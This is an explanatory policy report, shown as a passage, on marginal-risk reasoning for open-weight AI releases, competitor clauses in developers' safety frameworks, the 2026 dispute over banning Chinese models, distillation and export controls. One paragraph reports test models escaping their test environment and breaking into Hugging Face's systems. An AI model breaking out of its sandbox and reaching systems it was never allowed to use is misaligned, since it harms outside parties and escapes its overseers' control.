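Tests can easily miss such small steps. Testers would need about 1,700 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% to 24% at the usual 5% significance level. AISI made ten attempts per model on each simulated network. Detecting a rise from 5% to 24%, the gap between web search and the new model, would take only about 50 attempts with each. Comparing a new model with an old baseline therefore takes fewer attempts and is better at revealing a gradual rise.

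One remedy is to fix the baseline at a date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use, and recommends that they state their choice and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

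A fixed baseline can be combined with a limit on cumulative damage. If the limit in the example were $1 billion above the starting point, the first three releases would pass. The fourth would fail because it would bring annual damage to $2.07 billion, even though it raised damage by no larger a percentage than the others.

The developer of the fourth model could fairly object that it was being penalised for what three competitors had done. Blocking its model would leave theirs in circulation, and would achieve little if someone abroad published an equivalent. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly argues that fixed standards are clear and consistent but could handicap a developer whose rivals use weaker safeguards. An old baseline also becomes harder to estimate, because analysts in 2030 would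 have to guess what criminals with 2023 technology could do against 2030 defences.

Officials could track both the cumulative total and the increase from each release. A high total would be a reason for governments to strengthen defences or seek limits that cover every developer. The increase from one release would show whether withholding that model would help. Both figures need updating after release, because people can fine-tune a model into something more dangerous than the version that testers saw. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes deciding in advance what would trigger a new evaluation.

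### Marginal risk in developers' safety frameworks

By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks, which set out how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks from their AI models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models.

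The companies chose different baselines. Amazon counted the help a model gives beyond public research and existing tools, "such as internet search". Microsoft compared its models with available tools and information, "including currently available open-weights models". Under Meta's framework of February 2025, a model reached the critical level only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". If two equally dangerous models were already public, a third would not meet that description, so Meta could have read the rule as permitting the third model's release.

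In the version of its framework used from September 2025 until April 2026, Google said it might adjust its security for a model if "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks", or if public models with weaker security were about as capable.

OpenAI's clause, added in April 2025, lets it relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It also promises to stay more protective than the rival. In May 2026 OpenAI still described the framework containing this clause as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

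The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that the company's systems look less risky given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on this argument to proceed, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what good it does by continuing, and how it has pressed for regulation. If the argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its rules because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency".

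Anthropic defends the change by saying that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also promises to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk. This partly addresses the worry about gradual increases, since the public would at least hear about the total.

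Williams and colleagues accept that marginal risk is generally a sensible measure and easier to use than absolute risk, but they object to using competitors as the baseline. They compare this to an airline asking a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because another airline had killed more people, and doubt that the regulator would agree. A company would also have to judge a rival's abilities and safeguards from outside, and would have a commercial interest in finding the rival more dangerous and less careful than it really is.

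A new model can add misuse risk even when an accurate comparison finds it no more capable than an existing dangerous model. It adds none only if attackers already know about the existing model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. For example, few criminals own the hardware to run the open-weight model Kimi K3. Many more of them could use an open-weight model that was just as good at hacking but ran on one desktop computer.

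The post *Marginal risk is BS* is blunter, calling the reasoning anti-cooperative because it makes an unacceptable total risk look like nobody's fault. It adds that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. A reply disputes this arithmetic, which does fail when the risks are large. If three developers each had an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster, removing one would lower the overall chance only from 99.2% to 96%. But this should worry defenders of the clauses more than critics, because each developer's marginal risk shrinks as the others become more reckless, which makes it easier for all three to justify carrying on.

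### Applying the same test to benefits

People usually say "others will release it anyway" about harm, but the argument also applies to benefits. In the earlier example of a company sorting customer emails, DeepSeek's V4 Flash limited OpenAI's price to $568 a month. If another developer published an equally good open model that cost $18 a month less to use, the limit would fall to $550. The new model would save the company at most $18 a month, whereas V4 Flash may have saved it hundreds.

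Let B be the benefit a model would bring if nothing like it existed, and H the expected harm. Let b be the share of the benefit that people would get without this release, and h the share of the harm that would happen without it. The release then adds:

(1 − b)B − (1 − h)H

Suppose B is $2 billion and H is $5 billion.

| What else is available | b | h | Net value of the release |
|---|---|---|---|
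| Nothing similar | 0% | 0% | −$3.0 billion |
| An equal open model that everyone can use | 90% | 90% | −$0.3 billion |
| An equal open model that criminals use but most lawful firms can't | 20% | 90% | +$1.1 billion |
| A closed service with strong safeguards | 80% | 10% | −$4.1 billion |

If another model would replace the same share of a release's benefit as of its harm, the decision to release matters less, but the balance between benefit and harm stays the same. The argument that "others will release it anyway" therefore favours release only if the other model would replace a larger share of the harm than of the benefit.

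That can happen when law or policy keeps honest users away from a model. A US government contractor under a procurement ban may be unable to use a Chinese model that a ransomware gang can download. When Meta published Muse Spark Open in October 2026, such contractors gained a much better model than any they had been allowed to use, while criminals already had K3 and GLM-5.3. If Muse Spark Open helps attackers no more than those models do, it added considerable competition and little danger.

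Licences can have the same effect. Releasing a model as capable as K3 under the MIT licence would let large cloud companies compete on price while giving criminals little they don't already have.

A well-protected closed service already gives lawful firms most of what they need and gives criminals little, so publishing an equal model would add far more harm than benefit. But how much lawful firms benefit from the closed service depends on its price and terms. If only one company offers it and charges heavily, they benefit less, and the case for an open model is stronger.

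Each side can distort the result by mixing baselines. A company that counts the full $2 billion of benefit but only the 10% of harm that an existing open model doesn't cause would report a gain of $1.5 billion. An opponent who counts all the harm but only a tenth of the benefit would report a loss of $4.8 billion. Using the same baseline for benefit and harm, as in the second row of the table, gives a loss of $0.3 billion.

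Often a comparable model does not exist yet. If one would appear in three months, releasing now brings both the benefits and the harm forward by three months. Defenders also lose three months of preparation, so releasing early can increase the harm more than the benefit.

Researchers have measured the benefits of open models even less than the risks. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues called the economic benefits largely undocumented and urged competition regulators to measure them. Nagle and Yue later measured marginal benefit against a closed baseline by estimating what open models saved their users. Their estimate covers all open models together, so the figure for one more release among several good ones would be far smaller.

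### Burden of proof and rare disasters

Competition officials and safety researchers can both use marginal risk to ask what would change if a developer published a particular model, compared with a stated alternative. They can agree on the alternative and still disagree about what to do when the evidence is unclear.

The results of the laboratory trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues were consistent with both no effect and a dangerous amount of help. Given such results, people who think opponents of a release must prove added danger would allow it, while those who think the developer must prove safety would block it.

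Kapoor and colleagues lean towards the first view, since they want sufficient justification before governments impose heavy burdens on open developers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls for the most intensive testing, and an outside audit, when an open model is more capable than the best closed ones. Making the burden depend on the baseline in this way is reasonable, because there is some evidence of what happens when people have the abilities of a model that trails an existing open one, but no such evidence for a model ahead of all others.

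Developers have not agreed on how much added help is too much. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) notes that all current biology thresholds refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help beyond baseline resources, which leaves each developer to decide what the word means.

Marginal risk is even harder to measure for rare disasters. Suppose a release would raise the yearly chance of a $1 trillion pandemic from 0.10% to 0.12%. That adds $200 million a year in expected damage, the same amount the new model would add through hospital attacks compared with the best open model. Hospitals would see those attacks every year, so officials could check the estimate against the record. No experiment could detect that change in pandemic risk, and a decade without a pandemic would be almost no evidence about it. People who give extra weight to catastrophes would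 block the release because of the pandemic risk but might tolerate the hospital attacks, while people who go by average damage would treat the two risks alike. Measuring marginal risk more precisely would not resolve their disagreement.

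## Whether restricting open models protects incumbents

Much of the argument over the burden of proof comes from companies with money at stake. Closed developers can charge more if the government restricts free models, so critics distrust their warnings about misuse. Chip and cloud companies earn more when models are free, which is a reason to distrust their praise of openness. The two camps clashed in July 2026 over reports that officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Such a ban would have weakened competition and hardly hindered criminals. Many people suspected Anthropic of wanting the ban, but it publicly opposed it. It does support chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, which could hold back its cheapest rivals more than the ban would have.

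### The charge and its mirror image

Regulatory capture means that companies bend regulation to serve themselves instead of the public. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, accused the leading closed developers of this on 19 July, writing that they "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) quotes him, along with a source close to the administration who said that leading AI labs or their allies propose a ban on open models every three to five months. Axios named neither the source nor the labs, so outsiders can't check the source's account.

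Closed developers would gain from a ban. In the earlier example of a company that sorts customer emails, OpenAI could charge at most $568 a month because DeepSeek's V4 Flash would do the job for $168. If a ban left the company with an equally good American open model that cost $300, OpenAI could charge $700. If no open model remained, only competition from other closed developers would hold the price down. This gain would not prove that OpenAI lobbied for the ban, since it would benefit either way.

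The same suspicion applies to companies that sell products used with free models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that most of the technology companies defending open weights that July had business interests in them, and that many also wanted to curb the market power of Anthropic and OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that an official accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Nvidia had a further interest in that dispute, because proof of the accusation would have strengthened the case for tighter limits on its sales.

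### From Kimi K3 to the open letter

Days after K3 appeared in mid-July, Axios reported that parts of the administration were again looking for ways to ban advanced Chinese models. Officials had considered four measures in 2025. The Commerce Department weighed putting Chinese developers on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, and drafted rules against their models under its supply-chain powers. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Security agencies considered an advisory discouraging use of the models. Officials who feared stifling innovation stopped all four measures, but some of those officials had left by the time K3 appeared.

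The White House chief of staff and the treasury and commerce secretaries spent weeks debating how far to intervene, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which cites the New York Times. The options included sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models.

The letter that NVIDIA and others published on 24 July had 25 signatories, among them Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and Y Combinator. PPC Land counted 77 when it covered Anthropic's reply a few days later. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports 235 by 2 August and credits Microsoft with organising the letter. A later version has about 270 names, including Amazon, the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave.

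Google and OpenAI did not sign at first, but did so over the weekend of 25 and 26 July, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Both depend on selling closed models, so their signatures are evidence that not all closed developers wanted a ban. The evidence is weak because the signatories asked the government only to avoid "premature restrictions", which doesn't commit them to opposing later ones, and because both companies also publish open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* describes Anthropic as the only frontier developer that declined to sign.

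### Where the letter and the reply differ

Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July, the day Moonshot released K3's weights. He agreed with the signatories about competition and agreed that a model can't be recalled once it is released.

| Question | Signatories of the letter | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Do open weights strengthen competition? | Yes, among model developers and in cloud, chips, applications and services | Yes, "at least for some use cases" |
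| Can a developer recall released weights? | No, and modified versions are hard to trace | No, and guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply |
| Does openness make safeguards easier to develop? | Yes, because many outsiders can find faults and fix them | Not necessarily, and the opposite is at least as likely |
| Does broad access favour defenders? | Yes, because they need models comparable to the attackers' | Not necessarily, and biology may strongly favour attackers |
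| How should governments treat distillation? | Protect ordinary use and target unlawful extraction | Target industrial-scale operations |
| What else should governments do? | Widen access to computing and shared training data, and avoid premature restrictions | Keep advanced chips from China and require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models |

The two sides' arguments about safeguards partly address different issues. Outside researchers can study a model more thoroughly with its weights, and may find weaknesses the developer missed. But an attacker can ignore any fix they publish. K3.1 Pro never refused an attack in AISI's tests, which suggests that openness has not yet produced effective safeguards. Amodei allowed that this could change, citing work by Anthropic and the research company AE Studio on modular training as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

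The signatories also argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face that month partly supports this. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), an analysis by a British law firm, OpenAI was testing closed models that were less likely to refuse requests when they escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI took about ten days to identify the problem. But outsiders did detect the break-in, and Hugging Face contained it before anyone there knew which models were responsible. The case shows that keeping weights private doesn't make a developer careful, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if criminals had those weights.

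Both sides appeal to evidence, but the signatories called for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wanted tests before release. If officials wait for harm to occur, they can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded. The signatories also favoured rigorous evaluation, so they could accept a danger demonstrated in a test as a reason to act, though they did not say they would.

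### Whom a ban on use would affect

Amodei's main objection to a ban was that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Criminals would ignore it, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* notes that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce. Large companies with lawyers would still comply, and closed developers keep their prices down because these customers can switch to open models.

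Two congressional committees later documented how such companies use the models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, a food delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

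Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything. A ban would therefore have cost the two companies money without taking any direct income from Alibaba or its competitors, although it might have reduced the Chinese developers' influence.

A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A rule against Airbnb's use of Qwen would not have protected those institutions, because attackers can be anywhere.

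The committees' better argument for limiting lawful use is that a model might harm the company using it. They warned that Chinese models can behave differently in ways ordinary tests may miss, and that companies could come to depend on the models before licence terms changed. They compared the models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE telephone network equipment that Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. Models may be harder to trace than equipment, because developers can rename them and build them into other products.

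This is a reason to keep untrusted models out of power grids and military systems. But it is a weak reason to ban their use for summarising customer complaints, especially since the committees themselves say that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China. The committees also found that no American developer offered an open model with a comparable mix of price, performance and flexibility. A ban would damage competition most while there is no such American alternative.

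### Whether mandatory testing favours large developers

Mishcon de Reya calls Amodei's position defensible but notes that a rich developer can absorb its costs more easily than a small open-source team. If testing a model costs $10 million, a developer that sells a quadrillion tokens pays one cent per million tokens for the tests. A developer with a tenth of the sales pays ten cents per million, a heavy burden in a market where DeepSeek launched V4 Flash at 14 cents per million input tokens. Publishing the weights adds to the problem because other hosts can then sell the model without helping to pay for the tests.

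Amodei's answer is to test only sufficiently capable models. He welcomed industry proposals to fully exempt less capable ones, such as those from startups and universities. Anyone who can afford to train a model near the frontier can probably afford to test it. Mishcon de Reya agrees with this structure but says AI companies should not set the capability threshold by themselves. A threshold set too low would cover the small developers it was meant to exempt.

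A test that treats open and closed models alike could still block more open ones. If a closed model proves dangerous, its developer can still sell it as a monitored service, much as Meta did with Muse Spark, but the developer of an equally capable open model can't publish the weights and still monitor how everyone uses them. Closed developers would benefit, but the disparity reflects a real difference in risk and would exist even if they had never lobbied for tests.

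Amodei acknowledged that testing would have to be global to work and would need China's participation. If the US government tested only American models, it could delay open releases from Meta and Amazon while people continued to download K3.1 Pro. American closed developers would then face less open competition at home, but the danger would decrease little.

### Distillation and chips

Distillation lowers the cost of entry because a developer that trains on a stronger model's answers can skip part of the research that produced them. In September 2026, three US security agencies reported in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) that six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. According to the advisory, this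 significantly shortened development and reduced the cost of training. A competition official would normally welcome both effects, but the agencies also describe proxy services that hid users' identities and got around geographic restrictions, in breach of the American companies' terms.

Cheap imitation also gives developers less reason to spend money on research, because they have less time to earn it back if rivals can copy much of a new model's ability within months. Patent law deals with a similar problem by giving inventors temporary protection, which weakens competition while it lasts. Nobody yet knows how much protection AI developers need to keep investing.

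Critics cited by Axios reply that distillation is common practice among AI developers, and that Anthropic is in a weak position to complain after settling a lawsuit over pirated books for $1.5 billion. Mishcon de Reya adds that breach of contract is usually the strongest legal claim against distillation, and that terms of service don't bind people who never agreed to them. Anthropic's own conduct is a reason to be careful about giving developers broad rights over everything their models produce, though it doesn't excuse fraudulent accounts.

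The White House tried to distinguish between the two kinds of distillation. In July Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, praised legitimate distillation for producing smaller and more efficient models but called "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" unacceptable, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The letter's signatories and Amodei drew roughly the same line. The effect on competition depends largely on where the law draws it. A startup that trains a small customer-service model on a few thousand answers shouldn't face the same penalties as an operation that uses thousands of fake accounts.

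Some evidence suggests that the curbs are already slowing Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said Z.ai had missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, instead. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost access to computing power abroad.

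Delays of that size could protect Anthropic and OpenAI more than the ban Amodei rejected, because a late or weaker model affects customers everywhere, while a ban on use would affect only American customers. But the same delay would also give defenders longer to prepare for the next dangerous open model, so its benefits to safety and to incumbents are hard to separate.

Amodei supported these two measures mainly because he feared that authoritarian governments would use AI for military superiority and repression, a danger he said did not depend on whether they published the weights. He presented the effect on misuse by criminals as an indirect benefit. People who accept the misuse case for restricting weights can therefore support testing without supporting chip controls, which rest mostly on a judgement about China.

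### What the US government had done by December 2026

The government's response to distillation began in April, when Kratsios promised a crackdown in a memo (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). That month the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43 to 0 for a bill against the practice (IAPS, *AI Distillation Attacks*). The bill's stated purpose is to stop foreign adversaries from extracting features of "closed-source, American-owned" models (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*). Maldonado (2026, *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*) supports the aim but wants changes so that the law doesn't discourage legitimate research. Senators from both parties introduced a similar bill on 5 August (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, 2026, *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the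 Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act*).

After the protests in July, the administration dropped its harsher options for now. Its August framework lets companies submit closed models for review before release and explicitly does not restrict open models after release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, as saying that officials seem "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

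Zhou found that by mid-October the government had not added any Chinese developer to the Entity List over distillation. The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* cites a Reuters report that an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek, but the administration had not acted. Z.ai was already on the list and still published GLM-5.3.

The strongest measure was a November rule to stop companies from getting around export limits by renting advanced chips in other countries, announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). From 19 November, data centres need a licence to use such chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or parent company in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule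 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule restricts training models more effectively than running them. Feng's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (2026) reports that Alibaba and Huawei had already adapted their own systems to run K3.

The two House committees published their report a day after the rule took effect. Its 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, recording which models a product contains, and building an American open-weight alternative (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). By early December, the government had not imposed a general ban on business use of Chinese models.

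### Checking an interested party's claims

Almost everyone who knows the subject well has a commercial interest in it, so a reader who ignored interested parties would have few sources left. It is more useful to look for evidence outside the claimant's control.

Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, a competitor's model, and reported that it could build complete exploits about as well as Anthropic's own Mythos Preview. The House committees repeated the finding without naming Anthropic. CAISI and Japan's AI safety institute, neither of which sells models, also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable at hacking. Their results support Anthropic's general warning but not its comparison with Mythos Preview. Confirming that comparison would require an outside test of both models under the same conditions.

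Claims about distillation are harder to check because the American developers hold the records of who asked their models what. The delay at Z.ai is some evidence, since if losing access to American models' answers held up its own model, those answers must have mattered to its training. But the account of the delay comes from anonymous sources, so training records or later releases would be better evidence.

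Prices and the number of hosts on independent marketplaces support the letter's claims about competition, at least for businesses that buy models directly. Testing its claim about defenders would require records of how quickly hospitals, banks and software makers fix flaws compared with how quickly attackers exploit them. Neither Nvidia's sales figures nor Anthropic's predictions can provide that information.

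Admissions are more credible when they go against a company's interest. Nvidia and the other signatories had no commercial reason to concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them. Amodei also had no commercial reason to concede that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition.

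## The legal means of restricting weights and their effect on competition

Neither governments nor developers can recall published weights. A law can only stop a developer from publishing a model, or stop lawful companies from hosting and using it. American law could stop Meta from releasing weights, but it can do little about models published abroad. Only the Chinese government can stop Moonshot, which makes the strongest open-weight model. China's draft export rules of October 2026 may therefore matter more to the supply of open models than any American measure. The rules would still let Chinese developers sell the same models as online services, which would protect the developers' income but could end the competition between hosts that lowers prices.

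| Instrument | Who must comply | When it acts | Reach over published or foreign weights | Likely effect on competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export rule, January 2025 (not enforced) | Holders of the most advanced closed weights | Before weights cross a border | Exempts published weights; claims some closed models trained abroad | Burdens closed developers only |
| US order to Anthropic, June 2026 (lifted) | One company | While it sells access | None | Pushes customers towards rivals |
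| China's draft catalogue, October 2026 | Exporters in China | Before technology leaves China | Exempts technology already public | Could end competition between hosts of new Chinese models |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Developers of very expensive models | Before training and release | None over copies outside the developer's control | Could deter large companies from publishing |
| Antitrust safe harbour (proposed) | Developers that opt in | Before release | None | More American open models, but closer ties between rivals |
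| Procurement ban | Public agencies and their contractors | At purchase or use | Stops official use only | Shelters American suppliers |

### The US export rule of January 2025

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security placed an export control on the weights of the most advanced closed models in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The bureau wanted to prevent the theft of American models and their diversion to countries such as China, and it issued the rule a week before President Biden left office.

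According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), the export control applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Exporters needed a licence for every destination, but companies from the United States and 18 allies were exempt if they stored the weights under strict security outside China, Russia and other listed countries.

The rule exempted published weights because the bureau judged that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish without a licence outweighed the risks at the time. The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. This second exemption considers only the marginal risk a closed model adds beyond the best open one, since a foreign government has little reason to steal a model when it can download a better one. It covers more closed models as open models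 improve. If officials measured power by ability, it would now cover most closed models more than about three months old.

Under the rule, a company needed a licence or had to meet the security conditions to store a covered model in Singapore, but it could publish the same model to the whole world, including Singapore, without needing permission. The rule did nothing about criminals who download weights. Competition officials had little to object to, because the costs fell on closed developers and because hosts could still use any open model.

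The bureau also claimed authority over closed models trained anywhere in the world on chips subject to its controls. Gibson Dunn doubted that foreign developers would learn of this claim or submit to it. In any case, a foreign developer could escape the control by publishing its weights.

Companies were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that Commerce had not taken the steps needed to rescind the rule, which therefore remained legally in effect. A mid-2026 review by the law firm Miller & Chevalier said the same. A later administration could perhaps revive the rule without starting over, but published weights would still be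 exempt.

### The order to Anthropic as a precedent

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used a faster tool, an "is-informed" letter, to make Anthropic seek a licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department uses such letters to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and on a rule about foreign military intelligence. That rule concerns specific countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered foreign persons everywhere.

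The letter also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. The bureau had advised companies in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the new reading "a considerable stretch", because a customer who types a prompt never sees the model's weights or code. Handing over the weights themselves probably does count as releasing technology.

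Export law therefore fits weights better than it fits online services, but only until someone publishes them, because the export regulations do not apply to material that is already public. The Commerce Department could narrow this exclusion by changing its regulations, as it has for computer files that let an automated machine make a gun, which stay controlled even when someone posts them online. A similar exception for dangerous weights would let the department require a licence before publication.

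The order hurt some small customers more than large ones. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it. Three days later Commerce let selected "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, which Anthropic described as organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Putting them first makes sense for security, but a startup without government contacts had to wait. Mayer Brown notes that the bureau could instead publish technical criteria that apply to every developer. New companies could then plan around the rule, and officials would have less room to favour anyone.

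Foreign competitors quickly used the order in their marketing. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day under the permissive MIT licence and advertised access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen the day after that. Graylin and Rosenwasser see both releases as responses to the order. Neither developer could have trained a model overnight, so the order probably influenced the marketing more than the decision to publish. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable abilities were available elsewhere.

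### Where export controls can still work

An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would be porous and harm innovation, and that governments should instead tailor each model's release to its risks. Khawam is somewhat more hopeful and argues that controls can still work after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

Computing power is the clearest point of control, because training the next model takes thousands of chips, which, unlike published weights, cannot be downloaded. The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad slows new Chinese models whether or not their developers publish the weights, so it also reduces the future supply of open models to American startups.

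Governments can also restrict weights through the companies that host models. In the summer of 2026, US officials were considering whether to put Moonshot on the Entity List and make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare. The Entity List restricts exports to the companies on it, but does not by itself stop Americans from downloading their files. Liability would have more effect on hosts. A large cloud company can insure itself or pay for extra testing, but a small host with thin margins might drop the models. Prices would then rise even if no law banned the weights.

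Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said sanctions were "on the table". Sanctions would affect hosts of Kimi K3 more than hosts of V4-Pro, because only K3's licence requires large hosts to reach an agreement with the developer. Governments therefore have the most control over models with restrictive licences, which already promote competition the least.

### China's draft catalogue

Unlike the United States, China has the power to stop Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba from releasing weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that Beijing can certainly do so, by legal or other means. Beijing let Chinese companies publish DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so Webster infers that officials did not consider the risk of those releases unacceptable.

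Chinese officials were already discussing tighter limits when K3 appeared. In July 2026 they talked to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The podcast Trivium China discussed a Financial Times account from the same month, according to which the talks also covered sending weights and training data abroad.

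On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. It adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in a Chinese state newspaper, describes two tiers for large models:

- **Prohibited:** the core technologies of models trained on sensitive national data. The ban also covers AI agents that serve defence, core government work or key information infrastructure.
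- **Restricted:** what one Chinese analyst calls "important" models, which companies could export with a licence.

The ban seems aimed more at state systems than at ordinary commercial models. The restricted tier could matter much more to startups abroad, depending on which models officials decide are important.

The draft does not apply to technology already public through open-source release or academic papers, and foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. AsiaOne adds that the ministry promised to simplify licensing for open-source exports and for Chinese companies that run their own computing centres overseas.

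The exclusion for public technology would protect the copies of K3 and V4-Pro already in circulation. A new model is not public until its developer publishes it, so the first release of an important model might still need a licence, if only a simplified one. Officials could then examine the model before release, when restricting weights works best. One reason the ministry gave, which safety researchers share, is the danger of AI that can write and modify malicious software by itself.

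The ministries took comments until 15 November. Exporters had to register certain technology transfers from the day the draft came out. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro at about that time, so the proposal did not immediately halt open releases.

If Beijing refused licences for new weights but did not restrict online services, Chinese developers could keep their foreign income and would no longer compete with hosts that undercut them. Foreign buyers could no longer choose who hosts the new models. Suppose a successor to DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost the same but was available only from DeepSeek's own service. The company that sorts customer emails might pay $300 a month to avoid sending those emails to China. OpenAI could then charge it up to $868 a month instead of $568, and DeepSeek would also be freer to raise its price. Customers that must keep data on their own computers could not use the new model.

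Chinese developers gain attention and investment from open releases, which gives Beijing reason not to go that far. Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might prompt a clampdown, but doubts that fear of dissidents would, because the state already monitors online life closely. A serious attack could therefore change Chinese policy faster than American pressure would.

### Liability and shutdown duties

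Liability law can influence a developer without requiring a licence, because a company that may have to pay for a disaster has a reason to test its model first. California's legislature passed the best-known bill of this kind, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. They would also have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the model down.

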